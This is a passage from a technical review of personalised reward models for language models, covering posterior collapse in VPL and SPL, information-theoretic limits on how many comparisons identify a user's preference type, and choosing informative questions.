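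Kim and Kim apply this explanation to VPL, arguing that the prompt and response already give the reward model enough information. This is convincing only for pairs on which the types of user agree, because there the reward model can lower the loss without the latent. If two types disagree about a pair, the texts don't contain enough information to identify which type is choosing. Kim and Kim's version of UF-P appears to contain many pairs on which the types agree, so much of the early training signal probably goes into learning a shared reward.

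*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) offers a third explanation, that the encoder has to approximate a true posterior that keeps changing as the decoder learns. While the encoder lags behind, its latents are unreliable, and the decoder learns to ignore them. The paper proposes training the encoder more before each decoder update. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) objects that this takes too much time. It also summarises the earlier paper's distinction between inference collapse, where the encoder's output equals the prior, and model collapse, where the true posterior does. In the text experiments, inference collapse came long before model collapse.

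The fourth explanation is non-identifiability. If rewards do not depend on z, a user's choices are equally probable under every z, so the posterior over z equals the prior. An encoder that outputs the prior is then correct, and the problem is in the reward model. Wang, Blei and Cunningham developed this argument in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2021). Lucas and colleagues had already shown for linear autoencoders, in *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (2019), that the likelihood itself can favour collapse, even without the variational bound contributing. If non-identifiability is the cause, a better encoder will not help until the rewards depend on z.

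### When ignoring the user is the optimum

With a KL weight of 1 and one target per KL term, provably no model can do better on the objective by using the latent. Here X is the target pair, Y is the user's choice on it, and C is the context.

A shared model that reproduces the population's choice rates has an average cross-entropy loss of H(Y given X), the uncertainty about the choice when only the pair is known. A model that also uses the latent z cannot have an average loss below H(Y given X and z). The latent can therefore reduce the loss by at most I(Y; z given X), the information z provides about the choice given the pair.

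The encoder computes z from the context alone. Whatever z reveals about a new choice must therefore come from what it retains about the context, so

I(Y; z given X) ≤ I(C; z)

The average KL term splits into two parts:

average KL = I(C; z) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Here q̄ is the encoder's distribution averaged over all contexts, and p is the prior. The second part is never negative, so

predictive gain ≤ I(C; z) ≤ average KL

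Using the latent therefore increases the KL penalty by at least as much as it improves the expected log-likelihood, so a collapsed model is a global optimum. This argument depends on one shared reward being able to reproduce the pooled choice rates. If pooled preferences form a cycle, no shared reward can reproduce them, and using the latent can improve the log-likelihood by more than the bound allows.

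In the earlier pet example, identifying the user reduces the prediction loss on one target by 0.37 nats but adds a KL penalty of 0.69 nats. If people never picked the wrong animal, both amounts would be 0.69 and the two models would tie.

Several targets per KL term, or a smaller weight, change the balance. With N targets and a KL weight of β, using the latent pays off when

N × gain per target > β × average KL

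In the pet example, one target is enough if β is below about 0.53.

Koo and colleagues make a related argument that scarce data causes collapse in federated training, because on a device with few comparisons the likelihood term is small relative to the KL term. This holds if the objective has one KL term per device. But their published algorithm adds a KL term for every batch, so the number of comparisons on a device does not affect the balance between the two terms.

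### Why collapse happens at tiny KL weights

Few experiments with these models come close to the conditions under which the proof applies. In their control tasks, Poddar and colleagues varied the KL weight between 0 and 1 in four equal cycles over training. They used 0.0001 for Pets and 0 for UF-P. Kim and Kim also used 0.0001 for Pets, and tried three weights for UF-P, the largest being 0.00003.

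At those weights, information is almost free. Identifying one of four equally common types takes log 4, or 1.39 nats, which adds 0.00004 to the loss at a weight of 0.00003. Even a wasteful encoder that used 1,000 nats would add only 0.03 at the largest weight and 0.0003 at the smallest. The best possible model would use the latent, yet VPL often collapsed. The table gives VPL's active units in Kim and Kim's experiments:

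| KL weight | UF-P-2, 3B model | UF-P-2, 8B model | UF-P-4, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 91% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 91% | 0% |

KL pressure does not seem to be the main cause of collapse, because reducing the KL weight did not prevent it. On UF-P-2, the smallest weight produced complete collapse in both models, while a weight ten times as large left most dimensions active. On UF-P-4, changing the weight a hundredfold made no difference.

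The UF-P-2 results also show that active dimensions need not be useful. At the middle weight, VPL's accuracy was 62.4% with the smaller model and 62.7% with the larger one, compared with 62.3% and 62.6% for shared Bradley-Terry models. The encoder's means clearly varied from context to context, but they barely improved accuracy. They may have varied with the texts rather than with the choices. The swap test could settle this, but Kim and Kim report it only for Pets.

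Xu and colleagues provide further evidence that the KL weight alone does not determine whether the latent collapses. They tried 15 combinations of settings for a model whose objective includes SPL's guidance loss. Nine runs converged, and six ended with a much higher loss, which they attribute to collapse. The KL weights overlapped, ranging from 0.032 to 0.214 in the runs that converged and from 0.031 to 0.276 in those that failed. Two runs with 16-dimensional latents had nearly equal KL weights, 0.0317 and 0.0314, but ended with losses of 0.036 and 0.486. The failed run's learning rate was almost three times as high, but other settings also differed.

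A more plausible explanation is that early in training, even without a KL term, the encoder and the reward model each improve slowly until the other has improved. Suppose each person always picks the text about their preferred animal, and the latent z has one dimension. The untrained encoder places dog people at +0.1 and cat people at −0.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let the reward gap between a dog text and a cat text be w × z. Since z is mostly noise, the best w is only about 0.2, and it lowers the loss by 0.005 nats out of a possible 0.69. The training signal for the encoder's means is roughly proportional to w, so the encoder also learns slowly while w is small, and it receives no signal from the choices if w reaches zero.

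The KL term can then complete the collapse even with a tiny weight. Kim and Kim train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Once the reward model stops responding to z, the encoder receives a gradient only from the KL term, and AdamW can turn even a very small gradient into a normal-sized step. This would explain why the posterior drifts all the way to the prior at weights that hardly affect the loss, but it is a conjecture that Kim and Kim do not test. One way to test it would be to train with an optimiser that does not rescale gradients.

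Without a KL term, the posterior's width need not reflect uncertainty about the user. The same may be true when the KL term has a very small weight. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) found that a text model with a constant KL weight of 0.001 behaved much like an ordinary autoencoder.

### How SPL works

Kim and Kim's remedy, SPL, builds on the swap test. For each training context, SPL constructs a second one with the winner and loser of every pair swapped, as if from an annotator who disagreed with the user on every comparison. The encoder reads both contexts. Because they contain the same pairs, any difference between its outputs must come from the choices. SPL uses the swapped contexts in an extra loss term and in a more flexible posterior. It also changes how the latent enters the reward model.

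**The guidance loss.** SPL trains the encoder to respond to a swap as the working VPL encoder did on Pets, by reversing the mean and keeping the variance. Let μ and ℓ be the mean and log-variance for the user, and μ′ and ℓ′ those for the swapped annotator. The guidance loss is

L_guide = ½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first part is 1 if the two means point the same way, as they do in a collapsed encoder that ignores the choices, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. With μ = (0.6, 0.2) and μ′ = (−0.6, 0.2), the cosine is −0.8 and the first part is 0.1. The second part is smallest when the log-variances point the same way. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1 and multiply the whole guidance loss by λ = 0.00001 before adding it to the VPL loss.

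Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so means of (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) satisfy the first part of the guidance loss almost perfectly, although neither dimension would count as active. The loss rewards an encoder whose output depends on the choices, even if that dependence is weak.

The mirror property is also an approximation. If 70% of users are dog people, one dog choice raises the probability that a user is a dog person to 95%, and one cat choice lowers it to 21%. A mirrored latent that fully determined the probability would give 5% after the cat choice. The reward model can add the missing offset itself, so the restriction is probably mild. On UF-P, the swapped annotators prefer less helpful or less honest answers and resemble none of the simulated users. They are used only to train the encoder to pick out the part of its input that matters.

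VPL's posterior is a normal distribution, which has a single peak. SPL draws a first latent z₀ from such a distribution and passes it through a split-context flow, a normalising flow whose series of invertible functions can produce skewed distributions or several peaks. Each step shifts and rescales each dimension by amounts that depend only on earlier dimensions. Because of this ordering, the log-density of the final latent is simply the log-density of z₀ minus the sum of the logs of all the scale factors.

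The encoder also returns an extra vector c for the user and c′ for the swapped annotator, from which SPL computes

c_d = ½ (c − c′)  and  c_s = ½ (c + c′)

Exchanging the user and the swapped annotator reverses c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. Each step of the flow is then

z_k = shift(z_{k−1}, c_d) + scale(z_{k−1}, c_s) × z_{k−1}

Suppose c has one dimension and the encoder returns 5 for a dog person's context and 3 for the same texts with the labels swapped. Then c_d is 1 and c_s is 4. For a cat person who judged the same texts, c_d is −1 and c_s is still 4. The shift therefore receives the direction of the choices, and the scale receives what the two contexts have in common.

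Kim and Kim prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, this split gives a smaller upper bound on how far the final latents can depart from the mirror property. Their experiments are better evidence for the split, because a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. When they replaced the split with an ordinary flow, SPL's accuracy on UF-P-4 fell from 61.6% to 59.5% with the smaller model and from 62.2% to 60.6% with the larger one.

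**Feature modulation.** VPL attaches the latent to the item's embedding. SPL instead uses the latent to rescale and shift each feature e of the item:

e′ = γ(z) × e + b(z)

If the remaining layers were linear, b(z) would add the same amount to the rewards of both items, so it would not affect the choice between them. Personalisation would come from γ(z), which would increase or decrease the weight on a feature such as formality, or reverse the weight's sign.

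Kim and Kim state that modulation reduces the latent's influence when the model is uncertain about the user, but the design does not guarantee this. The reward model receives one sampled z without its variance, so a given value has the same effect whether it came from a wide posterior or a narrow one.

### What SPL achieves, and which parts matter

At a KL weight of 0.000003, SPL beat both VPL and the shared model. Active units are in brackets:

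| Dataset and model | Shared Bradley-Terry | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

SPL gained four to five points over the shared model on UF-P-4 but only about one on UF-P-2, although the share of active units was similar on both. It kept at least 70% of its units active at every KL weight tested. With the 3B model, SPL processed only 2% fewer training samples per second than VPL and used only 6% more memory.

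Kim and Kim also trained versions with only some of the components, using the 8B model on UF-P-4:

| Components | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| guidance | 57.2% | 0% |
| modulation | 57.0% | 0% |
| guidance and modulation | 56.9% | 0% |
| flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| flow and guidance | 62.1% | 94% |
| flow and modulation | 62.1% | 93% |
| all three | 62.2% | 96% |

Every version that beat the shared model included the flow. Adding either guidance or modulation to the flow gave almost the full gain, so this model didn't need the guidance loss if it kept modulation. It still needed the swapped annotators, because the flow uses them to compute c_d and c_s even without the guidance loss.

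Guidance mattered more with the 3B model. Removing it while keeping the flow and modulation lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%, eliminating most of SPL's advantage, but reduced the share of active units only from 82% to 79%. After multiplication by λ, the guidance term can change the total loss by only about 0.00001, yet it changed accuracy by three points. This is consistent with the conjecture about AdamW, since an optimiser that enlarges very small gradients would make such an effect possible.

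Other settings had smaller effects. With λ between 0.00001 and 0.001, the 3B model's accuracy stayed between 60.9% and 61.6%, but it fell to 59.7% at 0.000001. Changing η made little difference. Two flow steps gave 62.2%, compared with 60.6% for one and 61.9% for four.

To test robustness to noise, Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels in UF-P-4 and retrained the 3B model. The full SPL still reached 61.4% accuracy. Removing modulation lowered accuracy to 58.1%, with 80% of units active. Removing guidance as well caused complete collapse, and accuracy fell to 56.9%, no better than VPL's. Guidance prevented collapse under noise when modulation was absent. The experiment did not remove guidance alone, so modulation might also have been enough to prevent collapse by itself.

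### Different failures under the same name

Koo and colleagues diagnose collapse in a plain federated version of VPL from two-dimensional plots in which the latents of helpfulness and harmlessness users overlap. Other results in the paper make full collapse unlikely. With ten users and the Qwen model, federated VPL's win rates were 13 points higher for helpfulness and 9 points higher for harmlessness than those of a federated method with a shared reward. In a separate test, its win rates were 7 and 9 points lower on new users than on users seen in training, whereas a model that ignored the latent should have done equally well on both groups. The overlap may mean that the latent is poorly organised, or that the projection hides the dimension that separates the types.

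Koo and colleagues also cap the encoder's variance to stop it from matching the prior by widening its distribution. A cap below the prior's variance keeps the KL term above zero. With a maximum standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the term cannot fall below 0.32 nats per dimension. But the means could still be zero for every user, so a positive KL term does not prove that the latent carries information.

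*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) makes a more serious mistake by confusing posterior collapse with numerical failure. It reports posterior collapse in two simulated robot environments, a humanoid and a kitchen, on the grounds that VPL's encoder began to return NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined arithmetic such as infinity minus infinity) for the latent's mean. A collapsed encoder returns ordinary numbers, and its reward model still works as a shared one, whereas a reward model whose encoder returns NaN predicts nothing.

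The details also suggest a numerical problem. In the kitchen, each context held 30 comparisons between trajectories of 280 steps, so the encoder processed 16,800 time steps at once. Kalra and colleagues found that smaller contexts often made training more stable, although they saw NaN values on the humanoid with as few as five comparisons. If scarce data were the cause, smaller contexts should make collapse more likely. SPL's components do not address numerical breakdown, which is usually treated with a lower learning rate, limits on gradients and log-variances, and rescaled inputs.

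The same paper's accuracy results are better evidence of real collapse. In the simplest kitchen task, one user wants the microwave opened and the other wants the kettle moved. A shared model averaged exactly 50% over the two users in every training run, which suggests that the users disagreed on every test pair. VPL averaged 50.4%, but its accuracy for each user varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 39 points. A model that ignores the latent would produce this pattern if it predicted one user's preferences in some runs and the other's in the rest.

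### An order for the checks

The checks below go from the cheapest to the most expensive, and each one narrows down the cause.

1. Look for NaN or infinite values in the encoder's outputs and the loss. If there are any, fix the numerical problem before drawing conclusions about the latent.
2. Compare the model's accuracy and cross-entropy with those of a shared Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. Where possible, use only pairs on which users disagree, since the other pairs dilute any difference.
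3. Replace each user's latent with another user's, and then with the population average. If the predicted probabilities stay the same, the reward model is ignoring the latent. Latents from real users are safer than noise from the prior, which may be unlike any real latent when the KL weight is close to zero.
4. Swap the winner and loser in every context pair. If the posterior does not move, the encoder is ignoring the choices. If it moves but the predictions do not, the fault lies in the reward model.
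5. Count the active units and compute the KL term for each dimension, to find out how much of the latent is in use. Compare the spread of the means with the posterior's width as well as with a fixed threshold, because the latent's scale may be arbitrary.
6. With simulated users, give the reward model the true preference type in place of z. If accuracy does not improve, the data offer little to personalise or the reward model cannot use the type. If it does improve, the problem lies in the encoder or in the way the two networks train together.
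7. Train again with several KL weights, learning rates and random seeds, then try a different posterior or a different way of feeding the latent into the reward model. Judge each change by the replacement test and by accuracy on new comparisons.

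## How many comparisons are needed, and which ones to ask

Even an encoder that avoids collapse can learn only what a user's answers reveal about that user. The number of answers it needs depends on how many preference types it has to tell apart, how many of the pairs are informative, and how often people answer against their own type. A pair is informative if users of different types would answer it differently, such as a dog text and a cat text in the pet population. Trained encoders need more answers than the theoretical minimum because they also have to learn what each answer implies.

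### The information in one answer

A comparison has two possible answers, so three comparisons have eight possible answer patterns, too few to give each of ten types its own. Telling ten types apart therefore takes at least four comparisons, even if users make no mistakes. In general, telling K equally common types apart takes log₂ K bits of information, and one answer provides at most one bit.

Mistakes lower that limit. If people answer against their type with probability e, one answer carries at most

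1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With 25% wrong answers, the limit is 0.19 bits. Ten types require log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so at least 18 answers. The last three columns of the table give the smallest number of answers that could carry enough information:

| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | 2 types | 4 types | 10 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
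| 10% | 0.53 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 35 | 69 | 115 |

These are lower limits, and they assume that every question splits the remaining types evenly. Successive answers also reveal some of the same information. With two types and 25% wrong answers, six answers could in principle supply the one bit required, but the best guess is right only 90% of the time after six answers and 95% after nine. If an observer only has to name the right one of ten types 90% of the time, the minimum falls from 18 answers to 14.

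Comparisons that every type answers the same way give no information about a user's type, so including them raises the total number needed. If they make up half of all questions and the other half split ten types evenly, the minimum number of comparisons at 25% wrong answers doubles from 18 to 36.

Real annotators may be even harder to tell apart, since those in TL;DR mostly agree with the majority. For example, if two types disagree on 15% of pairs and users answer wrongly 10% of the time, a random comparison gives about 0.08 bits of information about the user's type, so at least 13 are needed for one bit. Rare disagreement also makes personalisation less valuable. Identifying the type raises accuracy from 50% to 90% on the disputed pairs, but by only 6 points over all pairs.

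### An ideal observer and a trained encoder

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested NP-BTL on a toy problem simple enough that we can compare a trained model with a perfect one. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. One type of user always prefers the larger number, and the other prefers whichever number is closer to 0.5. The two types disagree exactly when the numbers add up to more than 1, which happens for half of all random pairs. Users make no mistakes, so a single comparison on which the types disagree is enough to identify a user's type.

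After N random comparisons, the chance that none of them was informative is 2^(−N). An ideal observer would then have to guess on the half of new pairs where the types disagree, and would get half of those wrong. In every other case it makes no errors. Its accuracy is therefore

1 − 0.25 × 2^(−N)

| Comparisons in the context | Ideal accuracy | NP-BTL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
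| 3 | 96.9% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 97.2% |

NP-BTL needs roughly two to three times as many comparisons as the ideal observer to reach the same accuracy. It is about as accurate with three comparisons as the ideal observer is with one, with five as the observer is with two, and with ten as the observer is with three.

The difference arises mostly because the encoder has to learn the rule about sums above 1 from examples, whereas the ideal observer is given it. A small network will blur such a sharp boundary. Longer contexts help partly because a misread pair matters less among several others. The reward model seems to contribute little to the shortfall, since NP-BTL already reaches the best possible accuracy without any context, which requires getting almost every undisputed pair right. Training was also very short, at no more than 50 updates with 64 simulated users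 each, so more training might close some of the gap.

The paper's appendix gives the range of the options as −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. With that range, only one pair in eight would be informative, and a model without context would reach about 94% accuracy. The reported 75% fits a range of 0 to 1.

### When types often agree

Half of the pairs are informative in the toy problem, but in real data the share depends on how closely the types' tastes are related. Kobalczyk and colleagues study this with options that have two scores, such as helpfulness and honesty. Half of the users always choose by one score and half by the other. The scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the share of informative pairs is

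c = ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

After one comparison, an ideal observer either knows the type or has to guess, so it names the wrong type with probability ½(1 − c), which equals ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). With N independent comparisons, that probability is ½(1 − c)^N.

| Correlation of the scores | Informative pairs | Error after one comparison | Comparisons for an error below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
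| −0.7 | 75% | 13% | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% | 8 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 45% | 22 |

The positive correlations are the realistic ones, because a helpful answer is usually honest too. Even if users never choose wrongly, telling apart users with closely related tastes takes dozens of random comparisons.

Kobalczyk and colleagues trained four NP-BTL models on scores with correlations from −0.7 to 0.7 and one at −1, and gave each model a single comparison. All four came close to the ideal error, although models trained on more strongly correlated scores did somewhat worse. A learned encoder is therefore not always as wasteful as in the toy problem. The rule is easier to learn here because the encoder only has to check which item is higher on each score.

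With real texts, the conflict rate in the training data mattered more. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback pairs. Users who prefer helpfulness and users who prefer honesty disagreed on 50% of the pairs for one model, 75% for another and all of them for the third. They tested each model on disputed targets and varied the share of disputed pairs in the context. Every model's accuracy fell as that share fell, which the formula predicts, but the model trained at a 50% conflict rate was also much less accurate than the other two.

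A training example teaches the encoder to distinguish the preference types only if both the context and the target contain a pair on which the types disagree. With one pair in the context, 25% of examples meet this condition when the types disagree on 50% of pairs, and 56% do when they disagree on 75%. Pairs on which the types agree therefore weaken the training signal, and asking a new user about them wastes the user's answers.

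The filtering of the test sets therefore matters. In the pets data, Poddar and colleagues drew the context only from dog-or-cat pairs, even in the version whose targets cover all four animals, so each context pair reveals the user's type. The two types disagree on only one of the six possible pairs of animals, so four random pairs would include no dog-or-cat question 48% of the time. Bringing the error in identifying the type below 5% would take 13 random pairs.

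UF-P-2, as Poddar and colleagues built it, also contains only pairs on which its two user types disagree. One error-free answer is therefore enough to tell the types apart, provided that the encoder can identify from the texts which response is more helpful and which is more honest. High accuracy on this dataset shows that an encoder can make that distinction, but not that it can infer a user's type when information is scarce.

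A single comparison has only two possible answers, so it cannot separate three types of user. When Kobalczyk and colleagues added users who value truthfulness as a third type, they kept only the pairs on which one type differed from the other two. If each type is the odd one out equally often, an ideal observer will have identified 93% of users after three such pairs. With ten comparisons, NP-BTL matched the accuracy of separate reward models for the three types.

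### Accuracy with short contexts

Kim and Kim tested SPL and VPL on UF-P-4 with contexts of two to four comparisons, compared with up to eight in their main experiments. The accuracies are for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Model | 2 to 4 comparisons | Up to 8 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| VPL | 56.9% | 57.0% |
| SPL | 58.1% | 61.6% |

With short contexts, SPL's lead over the shared model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2. Some loss is unavoidable, because separating four types takes two bits, and two comparisons provide that much only if users make no mistakes and each question splits the remaining types evenly. Random pairs don't split them evenly when several types agree on the answer. The models also seem to have been trained on the short contexts, since 31% of VPL's units were active instead of none. Part of the loss may therefore come from a weaker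 encoder. The extra active units did not improve VPL's accuracy.

For real users, Lee and colleagues gave each method between one and nine comparisons from each new PRISM participant. VRF was the most accurate method at every number of comparisons, and its lead was largest, at 1.9 points, with only one. The closest competitor was *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which represents each user as a weighted mixture of a few prototypes shared by all users and fits only the weights for a new user.

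The result may reflect PAL's poor performance with one comparison more than VRF's ability to infer preferences from very little data. Lee and colleagues take it as evidence of VRF's ability. With full contexts, which averaged 9.6 comparisons, accuracy on new users was 61.6% for VRF, 60.8% for PAL and 60.2% for the shared model. If VRF did no better with one comparison than with all of them, PAL's accuracy with one comparison was at most 59.7%, below the shared model's. Fitting weights to a single answer probably made PAL less accurate than not personalising. The curve has no point for an empty context, so it doesn't show how much VRF learned from the one comparison.

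The pattern was similar on PersonalLLM and TL;DR. Two methods that fit each new user's weights separately improved with more comparisons, but VRF was already ahead of them at one comparison.

A comparison in these data can also carry more than one bit. For each PersonalLLM prompt, Lee and colleagues pair a simulated user's favourite among eight answers with that user's least favourite, so the choice of pair depends on the user's taste. There are 56 possible combinations of favourite and least favourite, and knowing which one a user has could reveal up to 5.8 bits about them. The encoder gets less than this because it doesn't see the other six answers, but it may still learn more than it would from a user's choice between two answers that someone else picked. The same applies to the PRISM pairs, which are built in the same way. An application that shows new users two answers and asks which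 they prefer will probably need more comparisons than these curves suggest.

Chen and colleagues report much higher accuracy for PAL on a version of TL;DR with artificial preferences, where a majority of users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of choices correctly, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. With 20, it matched its accuracy on the training users. One answer should nearly be enough to identify a user's type, since the two types want opposite things and length is easy to observe, yet PAL still improved between ten and 20 comparisons. PAL has no encoder, so amortised inference is not the only approach that needs extra comparisons.

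### Wrong answers in the context

When Poddar and colleagues reversed 25% of the context labels, as if users had answered inconsistently, VPL remained more accurate than a shared reward model. Longer contexts gave higher accuracy, even with more noise.

VPL's tolerance of noise is unsurprising, because noisy answers still carry information about a user's type. When two types disagree on every pair and a quarter of the labels are reversed, the best possible guess is right 75% of the time after two answers, 84% after four and 93% after eight. VPL's tolerance is good evidence that the encoder combines several answers instead of relying on one.

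However, random reversals are the easiest mistakes to correct, because they are independent and average out. Real users' mistakes may be systematic. If a user who wants honest answers tends to pick the longer one when the texts are difficult, more comparisons of difficult texts will make the encoder more confident in the wrong preference type.

Kim and Kim's experiment with noisy labels mainly concerns mistakes in the training data, because the test targets were probably clean. Reversing a quarter of the test targets as well would have lowered SPL's accuracy from 61.6% to about 56%, but its accuracy in the experiment was 61.4%.

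### Eight questions from a fixed pool

In Poddar and colleagues' language-model experiments, a new user answers two to eight questions drawn from the same fixed pool of 16 or 100 comparisons that supplied the training contexts. Kim and Kim also use a pool of 16 for UF-P.

The eight questions are therefore ones whose answers the encoder has already seen many times from every preference type. A pool of 16 questions allows 12,870 different sets of eight, and a pool of 100 allows about 186 billion, but the encoder only has to learn how each type answers each question. Any one answer then identifies the type of a UF-P-2 user who makes no errors. The experiment fixed the number of questions at eight, and fewer may be enough.

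Eight comparisons from a user's ordinary chats might not work as well, because they would be new to the encoder, which would have to infer the user's preferences from the texts themselves. NP-BTL's test with ten unseen comparisons is closer to that situation.

A fixed questionnaire is still a reasonable design for a product that can ask every new user the same things, but answering it takes effort and the answers carry limited information. If users answer wrongly 25% of the time, eight answers carry at most 1.5 bits, which is not enough to separate three equally common types. Answers to the entire pool of 16 questions carry at most 3 bits, enough for eight types. If users answer wrongly only 10% of the time, the pool can carry up to 8.5 bits. A fixed questionnaire also cannot reveal a taste that none of its questions covers. Poddar and colleagues, and Kim and Kim, would like to replace such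 questions with preferences that users express in normal conversation.

### Choosing questions by their information

If some pairs reveal much more than others, it makes sense to ask about those first. The standard measure of a question's value is the mutual information between the answer y and the latent z:

I(y; z) = H(y) − average over z of H(y given z)

The first term, H(y), is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone asks. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the user's type were known. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the user, and an answer can remove only that part. For pet users, equally divided between dog people and cat people, four questions might compare as follows:

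| Question | Dog people's answers | Cat people's answers | H(y), bits | Remaining if type known, bits | Information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog or cat | 90% dog | 10% dog | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| dog or rabbit | 90% dog | 70% dog | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| bird or rabbit | 90% bird | 90% bird | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| two equally good cat texts | 50% first | 50% first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Choosing the question with the least predictable answer is not enough, as the last row shows. Everybody answers that row's question at random, so the answer reveals nothing about the user. The answer to the dog-or-cat question is just as hard to predict, but it helps identify the user's type because different types answer it differently.

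The value of a question also depends on earlier answers. Once a user has picked a dog text, a second dog-or-cat question adds only 0.21 bits of information.

Poddar and colleagues apply this idea to whole batches of questions:

1. Draw many random batches of Q questions from the recorded comparisons, with Q between 2 and 8.
2. For each batch, run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers. There are 2^Q patterns, from 4 to 256.
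3. Use the resulting distributions to estimate the mutual information between the answers and the latent.
4. Keep the batch with the highest estimate and put it to every new user.

Random sampling is necessary in the first step because the number of batches grows quickly. A pool of 100 questions contains 3.9 million sets of four. The search happens only once, after training. A new user's answers then need a single pass through the encoder.

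Two simplifications make the estimate easy to compute, but either can lead to a poor choice. One is that the method treats all patterns of answers as equally likely. People are fairly consistent, so a user's answers to two dog-or-cat questions will match 82% of the time. Assuming 50% overstates how often the answers conflict, which makes the second question appear to reduce the information. With exact posteriors, two dog-or-cat questions provide 0.74 bits, but the equal-weight estimate is 0.45. Replacing one of them with the useless bird-or-rabbit question lowers the true information to 0.53 bits but raises the estimate to 0.53, so the algorithm would pick the worse batch. Weighting each pattern by its predicted probability would avoid this error.

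The other simplification is that the encoder's distribution over the latent is normal. Poddar and colleagues state that this gives the mutual information in closed form. But a mixture of several normal distributions has no simple formula for its entropy, so they presumably measure the reduction in uncertainty relative to a single normal distribution, such as the prior. The best batch would then be the one that leaves the encoder's distributions narrowest on average.

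The method works only if the width of these distributions reflects real uncertainty about the user, which is plausible for VPL's control tasks. The UF-P runs had no KL penalty, so choosing questions by width there might be no better than choosing at random.

Poddar and colleagues tested choosing the questions only in simulated control. For every number of questions tested, policies did better with a latent inferred from chosen questions than with one inferred from random questions. The main text reports that half as many chosen questions gave the same performance, while the appendix reports that about two chosen questions matched about eight random ones. If between a quarter and a half of random pairs are informative, two well-chosen questions should be as informative as four to eight random ones, which would explain either ratio. The saving would be smaller on data such as UF-P-2, where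 filtering has already removed the uninformative pairs.

### Adapting the questions to each user

VPL gives every user the same chosen batch of comparisons. This works well when a few general questions separate all the types, but a good follow-up question often depends on the previous answer. Suppose people who like formal answers differ mainly in how much detail they want, and people who like casual answers differ mainly in whether they want jokes. A fixed questionnaire needs questions about formality, detail and jokes, but an adaptive one can start with formality and then include only the follow-up that fits the user's answer.

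VPL could in principle also adapt its questions to earlier answers. Before each question, it would run the encoder on the answers so far plus each possible answer to each remaining question, which takes at most 32 passes for a pool of 16 questions.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* uses adaptive questions to fit a chatbot user's weights on its shared reward functions. For a pair of answers, let φ be the vector of differences between their scores on those functions, and let λ be the user's weights, so that the predicted reward gap is λ · φ. After each answer the method refits λ and computes

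H = Σ over past questions of σ′(λ · φ) φφᵀ + βI

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights (not the KL weight) and I is the identity matrix. H records how much the past answers reveal about each direction in the space of weights. The next question is the one with the largest value of √(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ), which measures how uncertain the predicted gap still is.

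For example, suppose there are two shared functions, one for formality and one for length, and β is 1. The user has made one comparison, between two texts that differed by 2 in formality and not at all in length, and picked the more formal one. The fitted weight on formality is 0.52, which gives a predicted gap of 1.04 and a slope of 0.19. The entry of H for formality rises from 1 to 1.77, and the entry for length stays at 1. A new pair that differs by 1 in formality now has an uncertainty of 0.75, while one that differs by 1 in length has an uncertainty of 1, so the method selects the pair that differs in length.

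The method also generates its own comparisons, so it doesn't depend on a fixed pool. It computes the direction φ in which the weights are most uncertain, then steers a language model to produce one answer with scores of φ/2 and another with scores of −φ/2. This requires the shared functions to score these unusual texts accurately.

The paper reports that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. In its experiments with users simulated by language models, the personalised reward model overtook a standard one after five answers. These figures are results of the whole method, including the small number of weights to fit, so the choice of questions only partly explains them.

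The criterion also differs from mutual information because it favors pairs whose reward gap is uncertain, even if the user's choice is fairly predictable. If a user's gap for a pair is probably between 4 and 8, the uncertainty is large, but a gap in that range means the user will pick the first answer at least 98% of the time, so the choice will reveal little. Multiplying φᵀ H⁻¹ φ by the slope σ′ at the predicted gap would correct for this. The omission probably matters little in the early rounds, because the method tends to select pairs in unexplored directions, where the predicted gap is close to zero.

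## Training a policy that takes the latent as input

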